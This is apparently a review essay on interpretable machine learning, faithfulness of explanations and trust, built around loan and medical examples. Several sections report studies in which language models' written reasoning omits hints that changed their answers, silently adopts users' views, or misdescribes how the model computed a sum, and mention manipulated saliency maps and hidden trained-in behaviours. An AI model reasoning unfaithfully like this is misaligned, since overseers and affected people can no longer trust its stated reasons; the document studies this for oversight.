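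Much of the loss comes from interactions like the one at the third bank. No sum of separate curves for income and missed payments can produce the scores 40, 34, 30 and 14. Adding one term that subtracts 10 points when both faults occur reproduces all four, and people can still read the model. Koike's tests show the same effect on a larger scale. On bicycle hire records, an additive model with separate curves had a typical error of about 100, and adding terms for pairs of features reduced it to about 49. But *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose performance when interactions among many features dominate the data. They remain competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones.

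The strongest recent models for tables are foundation models, large networks that learn from many datasets and can then make predictions for a new one without further training. Researchers have begun to build more readable versions. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) tested models whose predictions are weighted averages over known examples. They averaged between 82.79% and 82.88% accuracy on 55 datasets, compared with 83.33% for the best opaque version. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) describes a method that fits a separate weighted sum for each case. It came within 1.1 percentage points of a leading foundation model and beat CatBoost, another combination of trees, in 266 of 386 comparisons.

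Whether 1.1 points is a small loss depends on the use. If a bank with 100,000 applications lost that much accuracy, it would make 1,100 more mistakes. Rudin's proposed rule covers models with the same performance and does not define how large a difference still counts as the same. Tests on fixed datasets also do not measure gains like those from correcting the data in her New York project. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models and measuring the gain from each increase in complexity, which would let a bank settle the question for its own data.

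Nobody could make sense of a formula over individual pixels, so researchers have to define readability differently for images. Rudin describes a network that learns typical parts of training pictures, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It compares parts of a new picture with these prototypes and adds up the similarities to choose a species. The comparisons are part of the calculation, and the network was about as accurate as the black boxes it was derived from. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites several similar networks from 2018 to 2020 and claims that none of them sacrifices accuracy. The viewer can see which two patches the network matched but not why they count as similar, because the earlier layers are as opaque as those of the black boxes. The network is therefore readable in a much weaker sense than the loan formula.

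A short weighted list of words can sort messages by topic, and people can read the list. No comparably readable model can hold a conversation or summarise a contract, so there is no readable alternative for the tasks that people give to large language models. Rudin's premise is well supported for loans and similar decisions based on tables, where the second bank should at least have to try an additive model, but it does not extend to everything that AI now does.

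### Cases on the boundary

A decision tree with 12 levels of questions can have 4,096 leaves. People can follow one path through it but cannot read the whole tree, so it provides an intrinsic local explanation without an intrinsic global one. Rudin accepts such models and gives the example of a lending model that might contain hundreds of separate grounds for refusing a loan, such as a short credit history combined with a past bad debt. Each ground is sufficient, so the bank has to show the applicant only one that applies.

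A weighted sum can fail in the opposite way. Suppose the second bank compresses its 300 features into two numbers, A and B, and scores applicants with 3A − 2B. This formula is shorter than the first bank's, but a refused applicant with a low A learns nothing from it, because A combines 300 facts into a quantity that has no name. Ribeiro and colleagues make this point about features that people cannot understand. To make A meaningful, the bank would need a separate post-hoc analysis of how A depends on the account history.

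The method of Eisenberg and colleagues is harder to classify because its explanation is intrinsic to the final calculation but does not show where the weights came from. The score is a weighted sum of the table's original columns, and the contributions add up to it exactly. But an opaque foundation model supplies the predictions that the sum is fitted to and selects the similar cases that shape it, and Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions do not explain this selection. An applicant could check the arithmetic of the refusal, but if a missed payment had lowered the applicant's score by 15 points and a neighbour's by only 5, the formula would not explain why.

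The reasons a language model writes out may not be the ones that decided its answer. Suppose a bank asks a language model to assess an application, and it answers "refuse" and then adds a paragraph about a missed payment. The paragraph is post-hoc, even though no separate program wrote it, because the model had already given its answer. If the model writes the paragraph first, the text becomes part of the input for the answer and can influence it. But billions of weights still connect the paragraph to the answer, and nobody can read from them whether the missed payment decided the case. If the language model instead wrote a rule, such as refusing anyone with an income below €45,000 and a missed payment, and ordinary software applied it to every applicant, the rule would be the model that makes the decisions, and the applicant could read it.

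## Whether an explanation reports what the model did

Someone who reads a clear refusal letter still can't tell whether it is true. The second bank's letter was easy to believe but gave the wrong reasons, so it lacked faithfulness. Researchers have several tests for faithfulness, but most are indirect because nobody has a list of a network's true reasons to compare an explanation with.

### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

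Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. A printout of the second bank's 1.3 million weights is faithful but convinces nobody, while the letter is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasons.

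Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out two obvious ways to measure faithfulness. One is to ask people how good an explanation is. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so ratings measure how plausible the explanation seems. The other is to check whether people make better decisions with the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the highlighted words would make the right answers more convincing, but the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

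Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to models that their makers call readable, and warn against accepting Rudin's argument for such models uncritically. Attention weights control how much a language model draws on each word. Some researchers treated them as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness. The first bank's formula is a faithful explanation because it is the whole calculation.

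It is also unclear what it means for two models to reason in the same way. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, many tests assume that models reason alike if they always give the same outputs. This is doubtful. One program might multiply 12 by 15 by adding fifteen twelves, and another by adding 120 and 60. Their outputs always agree, but a description of how one works is false of the other. A loan applicant may not care about this difference, since they mainly need to know which facts would have changed the outcome. It matters more to someone who wants to predict how a model will behave in untested situations.

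### Deleting inputs, randomising weights and planting causes

An analyst can test an explanation that names the most important inputs. If it is right, removing those inputs should change the output a lot, and keeping only those inputs should leave it roughly as it was. The second bank's analyst similarly exposed the false letter by rerunning the file with changed values.

But deletion can also make a true explanation look false. Suppose a network refuses anyone who has many cash withdrawals or frequent overdrafts, and an applicant has both. Deleting either one leaves the refusal in place, although each was sufficient for it. The test works best when inputs contribute independently, which they did not at the third bank. There is also no natural way to blank out an entry in a loan file. If the analyst fills the gaps with average values, the result may be a customer unlike any in the training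 data, and that may itself affect the network's output.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, altered the model instead of the input. They took networks trained to classify pictures and replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, it should change when those weights are replaced. Plain gradient maps changed, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients from one of the last layers. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same maps as before. In maps from two other methods, the bird in a test picture stayed visible after several layers were randomized, although the positive and negative attributions were scrambled.

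In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the pictures, as did an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any model. A developer who judged these maps by eye could easily have accepted one that contained no information about what the network had learned. The tests can only rule methods out, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what they do.

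*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* made guided backpropagation look useless, but *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. Its tests used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network was trained to name the digit and another to name the shape, so the researchers knew which object each map should highlight. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right one, and its maps looked different from those it produced for a random network. The right answer is usually unknown, and this design supplies it only for an artificial task. A method that finds the digit may still fail on a lung scan.

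Newer methods have similar problems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that feature attributions and several ways of analysing a network's internal parts can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in emotional situations. The standard analysis found signs of a response because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and testing it against alternatives.

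People can also manipulate explanations to mislead. Adebayo and colleagues cite attacks that manipulated saliency maps, and a model's owner could use such manipulation to hide the real basis for the model's decisions.

### Methods that disagree, and what attributions cannot show

In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists about what they do when explanation methods contradict one another, and compared six methods on four datasets. One of their measures counts how many of the top-ranked features two methods have in common:

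Agreement = number of features on both lists ÷ length of each list

If LIME and SHAP each list five features behind the second bank's refusal and two features appear in both lists, the agreement is 0.4. Krishna and colleagues found that the methods often disagreed and that practitioners had no principled way to choose between them.

Two methods can disagree and both be right, since they may measure different things. LIME alone produced two results for the third bank, depending on which files counted as near. But an applicant cannot tell what the explanation in a letter measures unless the bank says so, and a bank with several methods could choose the most convenient result.

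Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for some attribution methods, someone who sees only the attributions may do no better than random guessing when answering questions about how the model behaves near the given input. Their theorems apply to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the output and a reference output. It is linear if the shares for the sum of two models equal the sums of their separate shares. SHAP has both properties in its exact form. The theorems also assume a moderately rich family of models, such as neural networks.

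A model with a single feature shows why. Suppose two banks score applicants on income alone, and both models give 40 points for €50,000 and 25 points for €40,000. Any complete method that uses the higher income as its baseline attributes 25 − 40 = −15 points to the poorer applicant's income at both banks. Yet an extra €2,000 would raise that applicant's score to 28 at one bank and lower it to 22 at the other, where the model has learned a curve that dips just above €40,000. The attribution is correct at both banks, but the applicant cannot tell from it whether a small raise would help. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that the problem remains with more features.

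Attributions can be useful despite the theorems. An analyst who knows that the model is a weighted sum can calculate the weight from the share and the distance from the reference, and then work out what a raise would do. For opaque models, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the question exactly and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. The second bank can run its model with fewer cash withdrawals to find out whether that would lead to approval. This favours the counterfactual explanations that the Court of Justice accepted in CK's case, at least when an applicant wants to know what to change.

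### Consistency as a substitute for the truth

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose to test explanations for consistency, since the truth about a network is usually unavailable. Their first requirement concerns a single method, which should explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently. If z₁ and z₂ are two cases, each consisting of an input and its output, and X(z) is the explanation of a case, the first half of this requirement is

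if d′(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ

Here d′ measures how far apart the cases are and d how far apart the explanations are. The limits ε and δ depend on the context. The second half matters because a method that gave income as the reason for every refusal would be perfectly consistent but uninformative to applicants.

The other requirement is that two methods with the same goal should give similar explanations of the same case, and different explanations when one is applied to a case very different from the other's. Schuster and Boge would check each method separately first, because several unreliable methods can agree by accident.

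Schuster and Boge hold that explanations do not deserve trust if they fail these requirements, and popular methods often do. They cite an experiment in which adding a constant to every input changed several kinds of saliency map, although the network's predictions stayed the same. They also mention studies in which LIME and SHAP rarely agreed.

Passing the consistency test is harder to interpret. LIME and SHAP give identical shares for the third bank's applicant when all four versions of the file count equally, but those shares would still mislead the applicant about what to change. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency does not guarantee correctness. Their work is conceptual, and they leave measuring how often consistent explanations are correct to future experiments.

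Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no approximate explanation will be faithful in every case, because approximation loses some information. They propose measuring how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. This would suit the second bank, which could report how often rerunning an applicant's file confirms the explanation in its letter, and withhold letters for unusual applicants. It also weakens Rudin's objection that nobody knows which explanations are wrong, but only if the bank tests each one.

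### Reasoning that a language model writes down

Language models can write out their reasoning before they give an answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and call models trained to produce long ones reasoning models. The text can influence the answer because it comes first, but it may omit other influences on the answer. To test for such omissions, researchers add something to the question that can change the answer, then check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

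In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought gave other reasons. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models on multiple-choice questions with six types of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, it appeared in only 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought and 39% of DeepSeek-R1's. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so detail was not a sign that an explanation was faithful.

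Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each type of hint. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and Young counted it as influential if the model switched to that answer, which happened 10,276 times. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

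DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice the figure that Chen and colleagues reported. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the studies, and the studies counted different things as an acknowledgement. Young's data, which were scored in two ways, show how much the last difference matters. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other accepted any text with certain key phrases and sent only the rest to a panel of three language models.

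| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to key phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

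Almost every chain of thought mentions the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 classified only about half of them as showing that the professor's opinion decided the answer. A model can mention the professor, go through the options and present the choice as its own conclusion. The first column comes closer to what faithfulness requires, though neither is simply wrong. Young did not check either procedure against human judgements.

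People who read only the final answer learn less about what influenced it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced a model. In 55.4% of them, the chain of thought contained words from the hint but the answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither did. Some of the gap is natural, since a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. But a bank customer who saw only the final paragraph would not find out that the model had followed a note in the file.

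Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, studied a more realistic kind of influence. They gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, together with evidence of the user's own views. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it arrived either in the user's message or through a software tool. The researchers counted how often an answer followed the user's views without any statement in the chain of thought that the model had decided to do so:

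Unstated adoption = share of answers that follow the views × (1 − share of those in which the reasoning states the decision)

If half the answers follow the user's views and the reasoning mentions this in 40% of those answers, unstated adoption is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. The decision appeared less often in every model's reasoning when the same text came from a tool or when the model had to infer the views from raw material. The gap for text from a tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. This is a serious weakness for any model that reads customers' files and emails through tools, because an auditor would want the reasoning to mention the records it retrieves.

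Tests with planted cues might exaggerate how often this happens in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) reports a test without such cues. Models answered pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" in separate conversations. Some systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, and argued coherently each time. The rates reached 13% for one model in commercial use but were only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on. Both of these reasoning models often failed to mention hints, however, and this test catches only reasoning that leads to a contradiction.

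### Which steps matter

A chain of thought can mention every cause of the model's answer and still include steps that made no difference to it. Some researchers therefore edit the text and see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short and inserted mistakes into them, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserts errors, to test whether a wrong step makes the model give a wrong answer.

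Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step without editing anything. They stopped the model before a step, let it finish the problem about 50 times, and recorded how often it reached its original answer. They then did the same from just after the step. The difference is the step's advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here *s* is the text so far and *a* is the step. *V* and *Q* are the chances of reaching the original answer before and after that step. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark changed nothing, but the second uncovered a sign error in a point's position, and the chance of reaching the final answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

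A reader could hardly have known which of the two remarks mattered. Du and colleagues asked language models to find the important steps from the text, and capable ones did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. Special training helped a lot with responses that ended in a wrong answer, but much less with correct ones. For one small model, the correct answer was already likely at the first step in 24% of responses with reasoning mode off and 61% with it on. In those cases, much of the written reasoning may have confirmed an answer the model would have given anyway. Most of the problems were mathematical, and all the models were fairly small, so larger models may use their reasoning differently.

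These tests can measure different kinds of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares editing the written reasoning with making the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step. It finds that the two kinds of faithfulness are related but asymmetric, so improving one may not improve the other equally.

Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a chain of thought may reveal misbehaviour even if it does not exactly mirror the model's internal calculation. That is a reasonable defence of using it as a warning signal, but a chain of thought is a poor basis for a refusal letter, because the applicant needs the reason that decided the case, which the chain of thought may have omitted. For some tasks, developers can avoid this problem by having the language model translate the question into a program that calculates the answer. The program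 faithfully records the calculation, but does not explain why the model translated the question that way.

### Reading the network itself

Researchers can also look inside the network and compare what they find with the model's own account. In 2025, a team at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The team found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When the team asked the model how it had done this, it described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

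The description is plausible and gives the right sum, so a test that only compared outputs would accept it. The model presumably learned to describe addition from human-written texts and learned to do addition separately. But the team's own account was also an approximation, because the team traced the paths in a substitute model that it had trained to imitate the network with more readable parts. The team reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

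Researchers built such substitutes because single neurons seemed uninterpretable. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that networks have more concepts than neurons, and so use the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped establish this view, disputed it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. From preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, when a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. A project he started in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an earlier model.

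Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) give more precise measurements for a single model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had AI agents write short descriptions of the model's neurons. Using a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is good evidence that the descriptions contain real information, although random text is an easy comparison. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

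In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion by examining what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron promotes the word "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. A description of what activates it would seem incoherent, but its effect is simple. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represent related concepts, so a person can still understand how the model stores the fact.

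However, understanding individual neurons is not enough to understand a decision. The LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number grew about twentyfold. For the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, the 320 strongest neurons per layer are enough. In a model with 40 layers, that would be 12,800 neuron activations for a single token, and someone would still have to work out how they combine. The attention mechanism, which moves information between words, also needs its own explanation.

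Researchers also cannot study many of the models that people use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the Goodfire work but points out that nobody outside the labs knows whether it applies to models with secret designs. It adds that at least some of the work probably does.

For now, reading neurons seems most useful to people who audit a model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that someone had trained into a model. A bank could use the same approach to look for neurons that respond to an applicant's religion. To explain one refusal, it would also have to show that those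 neurons changed the output, for instance by switching them off and running the application again.

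## Trust, trustworthiness and the argument from explanation

Even if the second bank could show that its explanations accurately describe what its network did, its loan officers would still have to decide how much to rely on the network. A faithful explanation might give them good reason to rely on it less. Anyone who claims that explanations create trust therefore has to say what kind of trust they mean and why an explanation should produce it.

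### Trust and reliance

Engineering psychologists studied trust in machines such as autopilots long before neural networks were common. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a human or a machine. Trust influences reliance, which is a behaviour, but does not fully determine it. A loan officer may trust the network but be too busy to consult it, while a colleague who distrusts it may follow its advice because the bank requires it.

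Both too much and too little trust can do damage. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted their autopilot and did not intervene even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* depended on a faulty navigation system, and the ship was off course for at least 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

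Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, but it can match on average and still be wrong in particular cases. Suppose the second bank's network judges 95% of salaried applicants correctly but only 70% of self-employed ones, and one applicant in five is self-employed. The network is then right 90% of the time. An officer who expects it to be right 90% of the time for every applicant is correct about the network overall, but trusts it far too much with self-employed applicants.

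Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that can support trust: how well a system performs, how it works, and why its designers built it. The officers can learn about the network's performance from a record of past loans, and something about how it works from an explanation of a refusal. Trust based on several kinds of information tends to be more stable than trust based on one. But Lee and See note that people rely on trust when a system is too complex for them to understand completely. Someone who can check every score with the first bank's formula hardly needs to trust the calculation, so a complete explanation might replace trust more than create it.

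### Trusting a system to keep a contract

People always trust a system to do something in particular. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call this a contract, and they call a system trustworthy to a contract if it can keep it. A person trusts the system if they believe it can keep the contract and accept the risk of being wrong. Whether a system is trustworthy therefore depends on the contract. The second bank's network, for example, might be trustworthy to a contract to predict unpaid loans but not to one to treat religious groups equally.

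An explanation can help even if a model's overall performance is poor. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues imagine a model that is right only half the time. Suppose half the applicants are salaried and half are self-employed, and an explanation reveals that the model judges 90% of the salaried applicants correctly but only 10% of the self-employed ones. Its accuracy has not changed, but the officers using it now know when to believe it.

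On this account, trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in the system's ability to keep the contract would also change the trust. An officer who trusts a good network because its screens look expensive has unwarranted trust. This may do no harm for now, but the officer would trust a bad network with the same screens just as much.

### A reliable program and a charming one

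Suppose the second bank tries two programs that advise its officers. One prints only "approve" or "refuse". Its advice is correct for 95 of every 100 borrowers, but the officers find the program rude and ignore it. The other greets the officers by name and gives fluent reasons for its advice. Its advice is correct for 60 of every 100 borrowers, and the officers follow it almost every time.

If the contract is to be right about at least 90% of borrowers, the terse program is trustworthy although nobody trusts it or relies on it. The officers trust the charming program, but it is not trustworthy. Their trust is also unwarranted, because they would probably go on following the program if its accuracy fell to 50% and its manner stayed the same. Lee and See cite research that found a similar effect. Software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant users,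 and more tentative software appealed to submissive ones, although tone does not affect whether advice is right.

By some definitions, the wrong program would count as more trustworthy. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, regard insight into a system's reasons as essential for trust and define trustworthiness as "the ability of the system to be trusted by the user". By that definition, the charming program is the more trustworthy of the two, and any persuasive explanation makes a system more trustworthy. They presumably do not intend this, since they also want explanations to cover the quality of the model and its data. The ambiguity is common. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, note that researchers use "trustworthiness" both for an objective attribute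 of a system and for people's perception of it.

### Whether people can trust a machine at all

Some philosophers think people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. In 1986, Annette Baier argued that trust differs from reliance because a person who trusts can be betrayed as well as disappointed. Her example was Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he overslept one day, he would disappoint them but not betray them, because they had only relied on his habits.

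In 2020 Mark Ryan drew a similar distinction for AI, arguing that it has no emotions and cannot be responsible for what it does, so people can rely on it but should reserve trust for the people and organisations behind it. This is close to Metzinger's objection to the EU guidelines. Other authors are more permissive. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* reports that experts agreed that trusting a medical AI means giving it discretionary power over a specific task, and that only warranted trust deserves encouragement. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* reports a proposal to speak of "confidence" instead, meaning the belief that what has happened once will happen again.

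If Ryan is right, the officers should not trust either program, but they still have to decide which one to rely on, and their reasons can be good or bad. The argument about explanations can therefore continue with "willingness to rely" in place of "trust". The dispute matters more for responsibility because, on Ryan's view, a customer harmed by a bad decision can blame only the people who chose the system.

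### Medicines that nobody can explain

The claim that explanations make people trust a system more is psychological, and experiments can test it. If it is true, this may be a problem, because a charming but untrustworthy program could also gain trust by giving fluent reasons. The claim that a system cannot be trustworthy if nobody can explain it is about the system itself, and it could be true even if explanations changed nobody's attitude.

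In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London used medicines to argue against this second claim. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and for half a century they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood without being certain why it works. Evidence that these drugs helped patients was a good enough reason to use them.

London adds that plausible explanations have led doctors astray. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London accepts that structural engineers can and should explain their bridges, because they know nearly all the relevant causes. Medical knowledge is much less complete, so careful testing is often better evidence than a theory. One person interviewed for *I don’t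 think people are ready to trust these algorithms* would similarly trust AI as they would a new heart drug that had done well in a good randomised trial.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue more generally that people are justified in believing an output if it comes from a process that gives correct results most of the time. Doctors may therefore believe the chemotherapy dose that an opaque program calculates if they have evidence that the program is reliable. Nobody has to follow the program's steps to get this evidence, which can come from comparing its outputs with known solutions and experimental data, checking whether a result is only an artefact of the model, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert judgement.

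Durán and Jongsma also think that explanations only move the problem, because if a second program explains the first, people need a reason to believe the second, which may be just as opaque. The objection is fair for a post-hoc explanation that nobody has checked. But the second bank can check one by rerunning an applicant's file, and the first bank's formula needs no second program. Durán and Jongsma are also not entirely consistent about this. As Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, they describe transparency as "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable.

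### When a good record is not enough

A system's good record is evidence about the future only while conditions stay the same. Véliz and colleagues imagine a program that assesses how serious a patient's cancer is. It has learned that patients from one postcode with a toxic factory tend to have severe cancers, so it rightly favours a severe diagnosis for them in doubtful cases. If the factory closes, continuing to favour that diagnosis will lead to unnecessary operations. Few people would notice, because a patient who has a harmless tumour removed looks like a successful case.

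Véliz and colleagues say aspirin is different because its mechanism stays constant, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. An explanation that named the postcode could warn a doctor who knew about the factory. But Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment. Their example therefore shows that a past record can be insufficient, but it does not show that an explanation is necessary.

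A model can also pass its tests by using a shortcut. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes a review of AI models that analysed chest X-rays for Covid-19. Many used features outside the lungs, such as a marker showing that the X-ray was taken with a portable machine, which usually meant the patient was sicker. Suppose a hospital uses portable machines for 90% of the patients who become severely ill and 10% of the others. A model that uses only the marker will be right 90% of the time there. At a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone, it will predict severe illness for every patient.

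Saliency maps exposed these errors. A defender of reliability can reply that tests at other hospitals would also have exposed them. Those tests would have worked only if the hospitals used their machines differently, and developers can use an explanation to work out which differences to look for. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) add that developers can use explanations to discard implausible models before an expensive trial. They see no need to choose between explanation and testing. They also reject the comparison with drugs, because medicine already demands different levels of understanding for different tools. For example, only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because someone has to control the ways the machines can fail.

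Accuracy on test cases can also be a poor guide to results in use. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time on their own. If they followed a 90% accurate black box in a random half of their cases, they would be right 85% of the time. If they instead followed an 88% accurate readable model in nine cases out of ten, they would be right about 87% of the time. This example assumes, but does not show, that doctors follow readable models more often.

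Finally, doctors owe patients reasons. Véliz and colleagues point out that an opaque program that recommends chemotherapy may have built-in assumptions about how much pain a longer life is worth, which neither the doctor nor the patient can question. Durán and Jongsma accept that an output's reliability does not by itself justify acting on it. If a program correctly predicts a raised risk of infection in a premature baby, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another may wait for symptoms because of the side effects. Durán and Jongsma think an opaque program can leave such choices open by ranking several treatments and listing the risks of each. This helps, but the ranking may itself reflect a view about pain and length of life that patients cannot see and so cannot dispute.

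So whether an unexplained system can be trustworthy depends on the contract. If the contract is to predict unpaid loans, a well-tested black box can be trustworthy as long as someone keeps testing it. If the contract includes giving applicants the reasons they need to contest a refusal, a system that nobody can explain by definition cannot fulfil it. In a 2025 review, Blackman similarly finds the case against autonomous black boxes in medicine compelling, but not the case against all medical AI that lacks explainability. In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) hold that explainability does not imply trustworthiness, and that people can be justified in using a tool they cannot explain.

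### From an explanation to appropriate trust

DARPA hoped only that explanations would help people trust the right systems. The argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. The explanation is faithful to what the system did.
2. The person understands the explanation.
3. The person can judge from it whether the output is good.
4. The person then trusts the output more if it is good and less if it is not.

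If all four are true, trust will follow trustworthiness, but the argument depends on every one of them. If each held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 41%.

A good explanation of a bad system should lower trust in it, and Jacovi, Miller and colleagues explicitly include this among the aims of explainable AI. If a bank judged the letters explaining its decisions by how much they raised trust, it would count an honest letter disclosing a bad reason as a failure and might replace it with a more reassuring one.

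Many explanations have failed tests of faithfulness, and people often overestimate how well they understand explanations. Even someone who understands a faithful explanation may be unable to tell whether the output is good.

### Judging an output by its explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to help doctors make decisions about individual patients. Suppose a model detects pneumonia in an X-ray and a heat map highlights part of one lung. The doctor learns which area influenced the model, but not whether the model used it properly. The model may have responded to the cloudy tissue that a radiologist would look for, or to a texture produced by the scanner. Doctors can easily assume that the model relied on the same feature they would have.

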